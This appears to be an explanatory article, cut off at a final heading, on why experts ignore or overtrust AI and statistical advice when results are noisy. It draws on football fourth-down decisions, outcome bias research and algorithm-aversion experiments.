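# Why experts ignore or overtrust AI advice when outcomes are noisy

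## Why results are a poor guide to the quality of advice

Doctors, investors and sports coaches increasingly make decisions with recommendations from statistical models or AI systems. The human usually has the final say, so a recommendation is useful only if that person can tell when to accept it. Experts sometimes ignore advice that would have helped them and sometimes follow advice that does harm. Experience often corrects these errors slowly or not at all, largely because of luck. When chance strongly affects results, good recommendations often fail and bad ones often work. Researchers have studied this problem most closely among laboratory forecasters, professional football coaches, tournament chess players, and supervisors who can overrule a machine.

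An American football game from November 2009 shows the difficulty. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, the coach must choose between kicking and "going for it". A kick either sends the ball far downfield to the opponent (a punt) or tries for three points (a field goal). Going for it means trying to gain the remaining yards, and if the attempt fails, the opponent takes over on the spot. The New England Patriots led the Indianapolis Colts 34–28 with about two minutes left and faced a fourth down on their own 28-yard line, needing two yards. Almost any coach of the time would have punted, but the Patriots' coach, Bill Belichick, went for it. The Colts stopped the play just short, scored from close range and won 35–34.

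The next morning, Sports Illustrated's *Why Belichick made right decision* (2009) reproduced a calculation by the analyst Brian Burke. Teams gain two yards on fourth down about 60% of the time, and doing so here would almost certainly have won the game for the Patriots. After a failure, a team in the Colts' position scores the winning touchdown about 53% of the time. Going for it therefore gave the Patriots a 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × (1 − 0.53) = 0.788 chance of winning. After a punt, the Colts would have scored about 30% of the time, leaving the Patriots with a 0.70 chance. Both figures are win probabilities, a model's estimates of a team's chance of winning from a given state of the game. Burke's calculation came too late to advise anyone, but Belichick had made the choice with the higher estimated chance of winning. He told reporters that it gave his team its best chance to win, according to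 Associated Press' *Sticking by his guns* (2009).

Burke's conclusion does not depend on his exact inputs. *Did Belichick Make the Right Call* (Sussman, 2010), a teaching note for engineering students at MIT, defines P1 as the chance of gaining the two yards, P2 as the chance that the Colts win after a failed attempt, and P3 as the chance that they win after a punt. Going for it is better whenever P2 × (1 − P1) is smaller than P3. With Burke's numbers, the two values are 0.21 and 0.30. The columnist Peter King, who hated the call, put P1 at 60 to 65% and P3 at about 35%. Even with P1 at 60%, going for it is better unless the Colts would have won more than 87% of the time after a failed attempt. Some inputs do favor punting, such as Sussman's example of P1 = 0.8, P2 = 0.7 and P3 = 0.1, but a critic has to believe something close to them.

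By Burke's figures, the better choice loses about one time in five and the worse choice wins seven times in ten, so anyone who judges them by the final score will often rank them the wrong way round. The Ringer's *Go for It* (2019) recounts that the former Patriots player Rodney Harrison called the decision Belichick's worst, and that Burke thinks people would quickly have forgotten the play had it succeeded. But some of the anger had nothing to do with the score. Tedy Bruschi, another former Patriot, said that the decision alone would have made his blood boil.

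A *noisy outcome* depends so much on chance that a single result is weak evidence about the quality of the decision behind it. The *adviser* is the person, statistical model or AI system that makes a recommendation, and the human makes the final decision. An *override* is a human decision, wise or foolish, to depart from the recommendation. *Underreliance* means rejecting advice that would have improved the decision on average. A coach who punts against good advice and wins has still under-relied. *Overreliance* means following advice that makes the decision worse, or following good advice in a way that harms later decisions, as a player might by copying a strong move without understanding the plan behind it. *Algorithm aversion* is narrower than underreliance and means preferring a human's judgment to that of a more accurate algorithm. A coach who listens to nobody, human or machine, under-relies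 without being averse to algorithms in particular.

### The advice, the decision and the result

People easily confuse three questions: whether the advice was right, whether the expert was right to follow it given what anyone could know at the time, and whether the result was good. A championship game in January 2026 illustrates the difference. The Denver Broncos led the Patriots 7–0 and had one yard to gain on fourth down, 14 yards from the end zone, where a field goal is easy. Their coach, Sean Payton, tried for the yard instead of kicking. The pass fell incomplete, and Denver lost 10–7.

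Going for it was the right recommendation if it gave Denver a better chance of winning than kicking, but two respected models differed on whether it did. According to NESN's *Did Sean Payton Mess Up With Controversial Decision Vs. Patriots* (2026), ESPN's model gave Denver a 69.3% chance of winning if it went for it and 67.2% if it kicked, while a model by Ben Baldwin of The Athletic gave 64% and 66%.

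Payton's decision to side with one of them should be judged by what he knew at the time. A backup was playing for his injured quarterback, and his defence had held the Patriots to 36 yards on four drives. Both were reasons to take three safe points, and a coach may weigh them better or worse than a model does. The weather is harder to judge. Snow and wind arrived after half-time and made every later kick difficult, according to Associated Press' *Sean Payton has second thoughts about passing up easy field goal* (2026). If the forecast was clear enough to plan around, Payton should have taken it into account, but the fact that snow then fell is not a further reason to fault him.

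Denver lost by three points, exactly the number it had declined, and the loss ended its season. Going for it loses 30.7% of the time on ESPN's estimate and 36% on Baldwin's. An observer who gave the two models equal credence before the play should therefore give ESPN's a credence of 30.7 / (30.7 + 36), or 46%, after the loss, a drop of only four percentage points. A Denver win would have raised it to 52%.

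*Outcome bias* is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out rather than by what the decider knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had 20 students rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides on a heart operation that relieves pain and adds about five years of life expectancy but kills 8% of those who have it. The students knew all of this, yet they rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. Each student saw both versions, spaced apart, and many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which probably shrank the effect.

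Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, removed that problem by showing each of 692 people only one version. The physician's decision scored 1.81 when the operation succeeded and 0.45 when it failed. Participants who said that outcomes should not count still showed a gap of about two thirds of a standard deviation, though the group was small and the estimate is imprecise. Most participants did not say this, and when asked whether one should take the outcome into account, they averaged above 4 on a five-point scale. They seem to judge by results more on principle than by mistake, so it will be harder to talk them out of it.

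Baron and Hershey describe two situations in which a result is fair evidence of the quality of a decision. In the first, the judge does not know what the decider knew, so a bad result raises the suspicion that the decider saw warning signs and ignored them. The second is a series of similar decisions with unknown odds. Someone who draws cards from a deck of unknown composition, for example, learns about the deck with each card. An expert with a new adviser is in much the same position and can in principle learn from results, but whether this works in practice depends on how many results it takes.

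### How many games it takes

Suppose a team starts to follow an adviser, and its true chance of winning each game rises from 50% by a small amount δ. An analyst compares n games played with the advice to n games played without it. Near 50%, the result of one game has a variance of 0.25, so the difference between the two observed win rates has a variance of 0.5/n. By the usual standard, the analyst accepts a 5% risk of announcing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of finding a real one. That requires δ to be about 2.8 times the standard error of the difference (1.96 for the first condition plus 0.84 for the second). Solving for n gives

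n ≈ 3.92 / δ² games in each group.

Because δ enters as a square, an adviser half as helpful takes four times as long to recognise.

Analysts have estimated that better fourth-down decisions would win a team roughly 0.4 more games per 16-game season. That is an average increase of 0.025 in the chance of winning each game (δ = 0.4/16). Detecting it would take about 6,270 games in each group, or some 390 seasons for one team. If 16 of the league's 32 teams took the advice and 16 refused it, the comparison would take about 24 years.

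The gain is too small to detect in a single season. Chance alone gives a team's win total a standard deviation of √(16 × 0.25), or two wins, which is five times the gain. If two otherwise average teams differ only in their fourth-down decisions, the team with the better decisions finishes with more wins in just under half of all seasons, the same number in about one in seven, and fewer in more than a third. Much larger differences in quality are also hard to see. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) found that, in a model of the league fitted to real upset rates, the strongest team ends a 16-game season with the best record only 30% of the time.

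Treating every game as a coin toss exaggerates the noise somewhat, because an analyst can adjust for the strength of the teams. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2025) compared ways of predicting who wins and found that the bookmakers' pre-game margin cut the prediction error by 12% relative to a coin toss. Even with an adjustment of that size, the analyst would still need hundreds of team-seasons.

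A longer season helps more. In baseball, where teams play 162 games, Luu estimates in an essay on decision-making that better choices by the manager could add four or five wins a year. At five wins, the formula gives about 25 team-seasons in each group, which is far fewer than 390 but still longer than most managers keep their jobs. Luu adds that when a manager tries something radical and some poor results follow, the team fires the manager rather than wait.

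### Why a chess move is easier to grade

Chess results are also noisy, even though neither dice nor weather affects them. An *Elo rating* measures a player's strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. A player rated D points above the opponent has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)), so a 20-point advantage gives about 0.529. Suppose that good advice makes a player 20 points stronger than opponents who were exactly equal before. Because the comparison is now with a known value of 0.5, only one group of games contributes noise, and the number of games required halves to 1.96/δ². With δ at 0.029, detecting the improvement takes roughly 2,400 games if none ends in a draw. Draws lower the number because a half point is closer to the average than a win or a loss is. If half the games are draws,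 about 1,200 suffice, which would take twelve years for someone who plays 100 tournament games a year.

Chess offers a second, faster way to grade a decision. A *chess engine* is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, and it plays far better than any human. It can compare the position after the best available move with the position after the move actually played, and the difference shows how much worse the player's choice was. This grade takes seconds to compute and doesn't change if the opponent later blunders and loses. A forty-move game gives each player forty graded decisions but only one result. The engine assumes strong play from both sides, so its grade can miss that a slightly worse move may be harder for a tired human to answer. The grade is still a far better guide than the game's result to whether a piece of advice was sound.

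Football has no counterpart. Analysts use win probability as one, but nobody can observe it. A model has to estimate it from the results of past games, which brings back the noise that the analyst wanted to escape. In *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2024) had 229,635 first-down plays from 16 seasons, but these came from only 4,101 games, and every play in a game shares the same winner. To measure the effect of these shared results, they invented a simplified football in which the true win probability of every position is known, and had a standard machine-learning method estimate it from simulated games. The shared results cut the effective amount of data by about half.

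A coach could grade a fourth-down decision by whether the attempt gained its yard, which depends less on chance than the final score does. But the aim is to win the game, and the coach again needs a win probability to compare gaining the yard with kicking for three points. The coach can therefore grade the decision only with another model, which the coach may distrust for the same reasons as the first, or with results from thousands of games.

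People can fail to learn even from clear feedback. Luu describes players of one-on-one online board games who confidently correct the strategy of much stronger players, even though their own low ratings appear next to their names and they have no teammates to blame. These are anecdotes from discussion forums, but they are enough to caution against blaming noise for every failure to learn.

### Sparse feedback and selective feedback

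Noisy feedback is often sparse too, either because few comparable decisions come up or because their results arrive late or are hard to interpret. *How to Make Good Decisions in Sports*, an article on training and sports medicine, treats the role of chance separately from the number of precedents and from the timely arrival of an unambiguous result. Noise and sparse feedback can occur separately, and they call for different remedies. If a company enters a foreign market once in ten years, the outcome may reflect the quality of the plan quite faithfully, but its managers will see only two or three cases in a career. A poker player gets hundreds of results in a week, each close to worthless as evidence of how well they played. An expert who gets plenty of noisy results can wait for enough of them to accumulate, but one who sees few cases has to use evidence from other people's decisions or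 from simulations.

*Selective feedback* means seeing the result only of the option taken, never of the option rejected. Belichick's critics saw the attempt fail but never saw the punt, which on Burke's figures would have lost the game three times in ten. When Baron and Hershey showed subjects what the rejected option in a monetary gamble would have paid, the subjects judged the decision more favorably if that option had turned out badly. Nobody can make that comparison on a football field, so everyone can imagine that the punt would have succeeded.

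Seeing more cases does not help people who never see the results of the option they reject. A coach who punts on every fourth-and-2 in his own half can do so for thirty years and learn nothing about going for it there, even if chance has little effect on each result. The same is true of a supervisor who overrides a machine whenever it recommends something unusual, a situation that has been formally modeled. Looking at people who chose the other option does not help much either, because they seldom chose it at random. Midway through the 2019 season, the New York Giants had gone for it on fourth down more often than any other team in the league, as The Ringer noted, because they were so often losing. A coach who compared the records of bold and cautious teams that autumn could easily have concluded that going for it on fourth down makes teams lose.

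## Laboratory forecasters who watch an algorithm make mistakes

Laboratory experiments can provide the feedback that is missing in football. For each case, a researcher can show people the algorithm's forecast, their own forecast and the true answer, so they don't have to imagine how the rejected option would have turned out. If people still abandon the algorithm when it forecasts better than they do, missing feedback cannot fully explain underreliance.

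*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies of this kind and gave the phenomenon its name. In the first, 361 people acted as business school admissions officers. They used real applicants' test scores, essay ratings, work experience and similar details to predict the percentile each had reached among classmates on a measure of success. A statistical model fitted to hundreds of past students also predicted these percentiles from the same information.

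One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true answer after each. A second group watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third made its own and saw the model's alongside them, and a control group skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants, with a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

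### How many people left the better forecaster

The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. In the admissions task, people's average error was 15 to 29% larger than the model's. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used a more predictable task, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's error in that task was nearly double the model's.

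Yet seeing the model's forecasts made people less willing to bet on it. The published test statistics imply that in the first study, people who saw both sets of forecasts chose the model roughly 40 percentage points less often than people who had not seen it perform. In the airline studies, the drop was about 13 and 15 points. In another study, 354 new participants chose between the model and a stranger's forecasts, taken from the first study. The drop was still more than 20 points, so attachment to one's own judgment cannot explain all of it. Watching the human forecaster err did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human.

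Some participants had a reason, though a weak one, to prefer their own forecasts, because by luck they had matched or beaten the model in practice. On the ten admissions bets of the first study, the model would have earned $1.78 on average and the participants $1.38, but the difference had a standard deviation of $1.52 across participants, nearly four times the model's average lead. Of the 90 people in that study who saw both sets of practice forecasts, 29 saw themselves do at least as well as the model.

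Most participants had no such reason, because 610 of the 741 people who saw both forecasters across the five studies saw the model do better. Those 610 still bet on the model less often than people who had never seen it perform. The difference was clear in three of the four studies that allow the comparison, but could have been due to chance in the smaller airline study. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the larger airline study as a replication because some similar, earlier studies had given weaker results.

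Watching the model make mistakes may have partly corrected people's inflated expectations. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task guessed that the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and that they would manage 17, when the true figures were 6 and 2. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own guessed 16 and 9, which was closer. But they were worse at estimating the model's average error, which was about 4.4 ranks. They put it at 6.5, while the inexperienced group put it at 5.1. In the smaller airline study, experience improved this estimate, so the distortion isn't a firm result. Either way, people still rated the model as more accurate than themselves on average, and many bet against it.

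One explanation is that people expect machines to be perfect. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025) describes a "perfect automation schema", under which users take any machine error as a sign of a basic defect but blame a person's error on circumstances. The guess of 30 perfect ranks out of 50 fits this account. But when Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in the smaller airline study how the model had done compared with their expectations, those who had seen it perform gave answers close to the middle of the scale, so they were not obviously disappointed. People also thought that humans learn better from mistakes and improve more with practice, which would make a human's errors easier to forgive.

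### Letting people change the forecast a little

If people dislike being unable to step in when an algorithm looks wrong, giving them a little control might make them more willing to use it. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, tested this by asking people to predict high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants were told in advance that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles, 76% chose to use them.

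People were more willing to accept a model they could adjust, but how much they could adjust it hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 participants, 47% accepted a model they could not change. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust its forecasts by up to five or ten percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was two. Participants with a limit of ten moved the forecast by only five percentiles on average, and those with a limit of two by 1.3.

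Participants made these choices before they had seen the model err. In a fourth study, 818 participants therefore used the model for ten forecasts, learned how far off their forecasts had been, and then chose again how to use the model. Those who had been required to use the model's exact forecasts became less satisfied with the method after hearing the results, while those who had been free to adjust them did not. For the next round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts chose to use the model's forecasts unchanged, compared with 12% of the others.

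Adjustments often made the forecasts somewhat worse, so the gain came from keeping people's forecasts close to the model's. Limiting the size of each change worked better than limiting the number of changes. In the airline task, participants who could change ten of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount accepted the model more often, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who had to accept or reject the model outright. Many strategic decisions, such as whether a football coach should punt, don't allow small adjustments, so any override rejects the model's advice completely.

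### Why noise itself may drive people away

The studies so far compare people who have seen errors with people who have not. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, proposed that the unpredictability of the task itself also matters. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, they found that people react less and less to each further unit of error, a pattern they call *diminishing sensitivity to forecasting error*. For example, the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by two feels larger than the difference between forecasts that are off by ten and by twelve. People who react this way will accept a larger average error for a better chance of being almost exactly right.

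The effect appears, for example, if the loss people feel from a forecast is the square root of its error, and an algorithm always misses by 4 while a human is equally likely to miss by 0 or by 9.

Algorithm: average error 4, felt loss √4 = 2.

H: average error (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5, felt loss (√0 + √9)/2 = 1.5.

The human is less accurate on average but seems better. More generally, if the algorithm always misses by m and the human misses by 0 or h with equal chance, the human seems better whenever √h/2 is less than √m, or h is less than 4m. The human's average error can then be almost twice the algorithm's. If m is zero, no human can seem better than the algorithm, so the preference for the human requires some noise.

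Noise also makes the advantage of a consistently better algorithm feel smaller. Suppose the algorithm's error is always one unit smaller than the human's, and the felt loss is the square root of the error. In a predictable task with errors of 0 and 1, the felt losses are 0 and 1. In a noisy task with errors of 24 and 25, they are about 4.9 and 5. The user feels only a tenth of the benefit in the noisy task, so a slight preference for their own judgment can outweigh it.

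Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes how Dietvorst and Bharti tested whether noise affects people's willingness to use an algorithm. They gave participants forecasting tasks that varied in predictability and let them use either their own forecasts or those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. As the task became less predictable, more people chose their own forecasts. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm was more accurate on average, because they believed their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

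That belief makes it harder for the theory to explain the 2015 results. In the larger airline study, every group correctly thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, so anyone who cared mainly about perfection should have bet on the model. Diminishing sensitivity can explain why people bet on a more variable forecaster, but those participants seem to have judged the model's errors more harshly than their own.

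Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, isolated the effect more cleanly. In one of the 16 studies, 501 people predicted the output of a "number machine", which combined three inputs by a fixed rule and then added or subtracted 1 at random. Half of them could rely on a model that ignored the random part, so it always missed by 1. The other half could rely on a model that guessed the random part, so it missed by 0 or 2, equally often. Both models had the same average error and the same expected payment, and participants' own forecasts missed by 1.77 on average. But only 36% chose to rely on the steady model, compared with 51% for the one that guessed. By the square-root formula, the average felt loss is 1 for the steady model and about 0.71 for the one that guessed.

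Making a model guess at something nobody could predict thus increased its use by 15 points. That gain doesn't explain why about half the participants turned down even the more popular model, although only 11 of the 501 had beaten the model they saw during practice.

People will accept only so much error for an occasional perfect forecast. In another of Dietvorst's studies, 92% preferred a model that always missed by 1 to one that was perfect two times in ten and otherwise missed by 4 or 8. The square-root formula gives the same ranking, with felt losses of 1 and 1.93. For some tasks, though, the formula gives too much weight to the size of a miss. When people rated forecasts of dice rolls, those who passed a comprehension check gave a perfect forecast 3.4 on average, one that was off by a single point −2.0, and one that was off by five −2.6, so they treated a forecast as close to simply right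 or wrong.

A representative survey, *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms*, found no diminishing sensitivity and no relation between people's taste for risk and their acceptance of algorithmic errors in three domains. It measured how many errors people would accept from systems such as credit scoring, whereas Dietvorst and Bharti studied how far a single forecast missed. Both results can be true, but the survey is a reason to be cautious about extending the theory from numerical forecasts to decisions that are either right or wrong.

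### When people prefer the algorithm

Other experiments found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people identical advice and changed only its label. Participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise. The researchers measured the *weight on advice*:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who guesses that a man in a photograph weighs 143 pounds, hears an estimate of 163 and moves halfway, to 153, has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In an experiment with 202 participants, the man weighed 164 pounds and the advice was 163. Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labelled as coming from other people. People also favoured algorithmic advice when forecasting song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119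 researchers who were asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected, on average, that people would favour the human advice.

Differences in what participants had seen explain much of the conflict. Logg and colleagues gave no feedback on accuracy, so no participant saw the algorithm fail. In the 2015 studies, too, people who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were indifferent. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without its practice stage, 88% of participants bet on the model over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over their own forecast. This suggests that self-confidence accounts for part of what looks like distrust of machines.

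People's reliance on an algorithm also depends on which humans it is compared with. In most of their experiments, Logg and colleagues compared algorithms with ordinary participants or averages of their guesses. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several studies in which people gave human experts more weight than algorithms. People can also discount an algorithm's advice without any feedback on its accuracy. *Blame the Machine?*, an article on personnel decisions, describes an experiment in which 130 graduate business students discounted a stock-price forecast more heavily when it was labeled as an algorithm's.

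Researchers also use the word "aversion" for different things. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) separate a preference for humans even over algorithms that generally do better from "softer" forms, in which people prefer humans in the abstract, without clear evidence about who is more accurate. *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity* found the same split in the literature and in the design of experiments. If an experiment attaches two source labels to the same number, neither source is more accurate, so the experiment measures trust in a label and can't show aversion in the first, stricter sense.

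People can also prefer algorithms and still underuse them. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people either that the advice came from one random person or that an algorithm had derived it from the estimates of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight than the single person's (0.34 versus roughly 0.25), but they also underweighted it by more, because they should have given the algorithm's advice a weight close to 1 and the person's about 0.5.

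### Experts who discount everyone's advice

There is less evidence about professionals, who are usually the people whose reliance matters most. Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to any advice, whatever its label, so they underrelied on the algorithm without showing a particular aversion to algorithms.

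With advice from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were also less accurate than the public's. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate, but they tested only three events. They scored each forecast with the *Brier score*, which adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no" and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. The algorithm's advice was 20% for the Tesla event, which did not happen, so it scored 0.08. The advice was 54% for the British event and 12% for the sanctions, and both happened, so it scored 0.42 and 1.55. Its average score was 0.68, which is worse than the 0.5 someone would have scored by answering 50% to every question.

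The advice of 12% may still have been reasonable. The sanctions came on 29 December, two days before the deadline, and one surprising outcome is little evidence either way. The same noise limits what we can conclude about the professionals. Hundreds of forecasters who share three outcomes provide far less evidence than their number suggests, as do football plays from the same game. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since 67 of the 70 professionals were men and the professionals were older on average.

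In *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task*, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) examined what makes people use or ignore a helpful rule. According to Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who knew more about the domain, reportedly baseball, relied less on the rule and performed worse. Knowledge can hurt performance in this way if it gives people plausible reasons to make exceptions when they should follow the rule.

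### What the laboratory leaves out

Professionals sometimes have good reasons to override an algorithm. In the betting experiments, participants had the same information as the model, so they could hardly ever override it based on information it lacked. A manager who forecasts demand, however, may know that a large customer is about to leave. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a study of supply-chain companies in which experts' large adjustments to algorithmic forecasts reduced error, while small ones brought no benefit. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* reports two explanations for harmful adjustments. Some researchers attribute them to a habit of seeing patterns in noise, while others found that forecasters' optimism and wish to make the forecast their own explained the harm. An organisation that bans overrides would also lose the useful adjustments.

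Surveys suggest that professionals underuse algorithms. In a survey of 149 professional forecasters, many either did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. In another survey, of 240 firms, those that used algorithms made fewer forecasting errors. But better-run firms may both adopt algorithms and forecast well for other reasons, so the second survey can't show how much the algorithms helped. Dietvorst and colleagues call for experiments with professional forecasters.

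The choice is also unusually simple in the laboratory. Participants commit to one forecaster for a fixed number of cases, risk a few dollars, and answer to nobody, whereas a professional decides case by case and may have a career to protect. Participants also learn exactly how far each forecast missed, but a coach never learns this about a fourth-down recommendation.

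## Fourth-down advice in American football and its margin of error

A coach who ignores a model's advice to go for it on fourth down may be relying too little on good advice or may have sound reasons to doubt it. Judging which is true requires knowing how analysts arrive at the advice and how large its errors are.

A football field is 100 yards long. A team that gets the ball into the opponent's end zone scores a touchdown, worth six points and almost always followed by an extra point. On fourth down, the coach must also consider where the opponent will take over. A punt usually leaves the opponent about 40 yards further from the end zone the team defends than a failed attempt to go for it. After a missed field goal, the opponent normally starts from the spot of the kick, about eight yards behind where the play began.

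The harm from a failed fourth-down attempt therefore depends on field position. Failing near its own end zone leaves a team's opponent within easy field-goal range, while failing near the opponent's end zone gives up three likely points but leaves the opponent almost the whole field to cover. Around the opponent's 35-yard line, a coach gives up least by going for it, because a field goal is far from certain and a punt gains little ground.

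### Romer's estimates in points

Since the 1970s, analysts have urged coaches to kick less often on fourth down. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer, 2005) set out the case that most later work builds on. Romer, an economist, wanted to test whether competition forces firms to make the choices that serve them best. Football seemed like a place where it should, because coaches earned about $3 million a year, more than a fifth of them left their jobs annually, and they faced the same kind of decision every week.

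Romer took 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons and estimated how many points it is worth to start a new set of downs at each spot on the field. The value V of a situation is

V = average of (P + B × V′),

where P is the net number of points the team scores before the next situation, V′ is the value of that next situation, and B is 1 if the team still has the ball and −1 if the opponent has it. Each value depends on the others, so Romer estimated them all together. Having the ball on one's own 1-yard line is worth −1.6 points, because the opponent is likelier to score next. The value reaches zero at about the 15-yard line and then rises by a point for roughly every 18 yards. After any score, the other team receives a kickoff worth 0.6 points, so a field goal is really worth 2.4 points and a touchdown 6.4.

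The method's advice is clearest two yards from the opponent's end zone. A field goal from there is almost certain and is worth 2.4 points. Going for it succeeds about 45% of the time, and a success is worth 6.4 points. A failure leaves the opponent with the ball near its own end zone, which is worth about 1.5 points to the team that failed. Going for it is therefore worth 0.45 × 6.4 + 0.55 × 1.5, or 3.7 points, and it would still match the kick if it succeeded only 18% of the time. The extra 1.3 points raise the chance of winning by about three percentage points. Teams in Romer's sample faced this choice nine times in the first quarter and kicked every time.

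Romer's estimates favored going for it with up to about four yards to gain in a team's own half, and up to almost ten near the opponent's 33-yard line. Coaches went for it on only 9 of the 1,604 plays where the estimates favored a kick, but they kicked on 959 of the 1,068 where the estimates favored going for it. Few plays are affected and the average gain on each is small, so Romer put the total benefit of better decisions at slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

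Coaches know things that these averages leave out, such as the weather and the state of their players. Romer argued that such knowledge could not explain why teams went for it on only seven of the 512 fourth downs in their own half of the field where the estimates favored doing so. It could justify this only if coaches knew that their chances were worse than average on nearly every play and far better on the few others. The attempts they did make should then have gone unusually well.

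Because first-quarter fourth-down attempts were rare, Romer estimated the value of going for it from 4,733 third-down plays, on which teams also try to gain the remaining yards. The results of 1,338 real fourth-down attempts, taken from all four quarters, were on average within 0.01 points of his estimate. Some of those teams were losing and desperate, which could have hidden the benefit of good information, but adjusting for the score and the pre-game odds barely changed the result.

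### From points to the chance of winning

Expected points are a poor guide late in a game. A team that trails by two with seconds left should take three sure points over a three-in-seven chance of seven, although both are worth three points on average. Romer avoided the problem by estimating values from first quarters only. In 2013, Burke and Quealy, a colleague at the New York Times, extended the analysis to whole games and built a "Fourth Down Bot" for the public, but its guidelines still depended only on field position and the yards to gain.

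These simple rules were of limited use. *Using a Special-Purpose Win Probability Model to Improve Fourth-Down Decisions* (Ruscio and Guiliano, 2021) applied them to almost 73,000 fourth downs from 2001 to 2019. Romer's rule recommended going for it on 40% of these plays and the bot's on 41%, while coaches did so on 13%. Following either rule was only weakly associated with winning. Following a model that also used the score, the time left, the betting odds and the weather was much more strongly associated with winning. Teams that follow good advice may be better in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how many wins the advice adds. But it suggests that some coaches had good reason to ignore the early rules.

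Burke, now working with ESPN, and Baldwin have since built models that estimate win probability directly. ESPN keeps its method secret, while Baldwin's code is public. A model of this kind has two parts. One estimates a team's chance of winning when it starts a new set of downs, given the score, the time left, the field position, the remaining timeouts and the pre-game odds. It learns this from the results of past games. The other part estimates what each choice leads to, such as the chance of gaining the yards or of making the field goal. If p is the chance of gaining the yards, then

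win probability when going for it = p × W(success) + (1 − p) × W(failure),

where W is the estimated win probability after each result. The formula for a field goal is the same, with the chance of making the kick in place of p. For a punt, the model estimates the opponent's win probability from the spot where the ball is likely to end up and subtracts it from 1.

Yam and Lopez (2019) used win probability to estimate how much coaches' caution had hurt their teams. They paired plays on which coaches went for it with similar plays on which coaches kicked, and compared the changes in win probability. According to Ruscio and Guiliano, win probability fell by about one percentage point on average after a kick and rose by about one after an attempt, though the results of attempts varied more. Yam and Lopez concluded that a bolder strategy would win a team about 0.4 more games a year, the figure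 used earlier to calculate how long a team would need to detect the benefit. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (2023) describes near-universal agreement among researchers that coaches had been too cautious.

### A close call against the Colts

Advice on a single play can be unreliable even when there is agreement about the general pattern. In the tenth week of the 2023 season, the Patriots trailed the Colts by four points in the third quarter. They faced a fourth down 17 yards from the end zone and needed three yards for a first down. Brill and colleagues used this play to show how much a recommendation can depend on chance.

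Their own model estimated that the Patriots had a 48% chance of gaining the three yards, with a win probability of 49.9% if they succeeded and 32.5% if they failed. It estimated a 90% chance of making the field goal, with a win probability of 40.6% after a make and 32.0% after a miss.

Going for it: 0.48 × 49.9 + 0.52 × 32.5 ≈ 40.8%.

Field goal: 0.90 × 40.6 + 0.10 × 32.0 ≈ 39.7%.

Going for it comes out ahead by 1.1 percentage points. To find the break-even chance of converting (that is, of gaining the yards), set the value of going for it equal to that of the kick:

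p × 49.9 + (1 − p) × 32.5 = 39.7,

p = (39.7 − 32.5) / (49.9 − 32.5) ≈ 0.41.

A coach should go for it if he estimates the chance of converting at 45%, but kick if he estimates it at 38%. Small changes in the other inputs can also matter. If the win probability after a success were 47.5% instead of 49.9%, the two options would be equally good.

An error of eight percentage points in the estimated chance of converting would be enough to change the Patriots' decision to a kick, and people's guesses can easily miss by that much. A Wharton research note describes a play with five yards to gain, for which the model's estimate was 44%. Nine members of a fantasy football league guessed between 15% and 72%, averaging 36%, and an NFL front-office employee also guessed well below the model's estimate.

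The Patriots' coach could not have learned from the result of the play who was right. A successful attempt raises the win probability by about nine percentage points and a failed one lowers it by about eight, and both changes are several times larger than the 1.1 points at stake in the choice. A second model, Baldwin's public one, did not settle the question either. It put the gain from going for it at 3.6 percentage points and labelled that a strong recommendation.

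### Why 600,825 plays hold so little information

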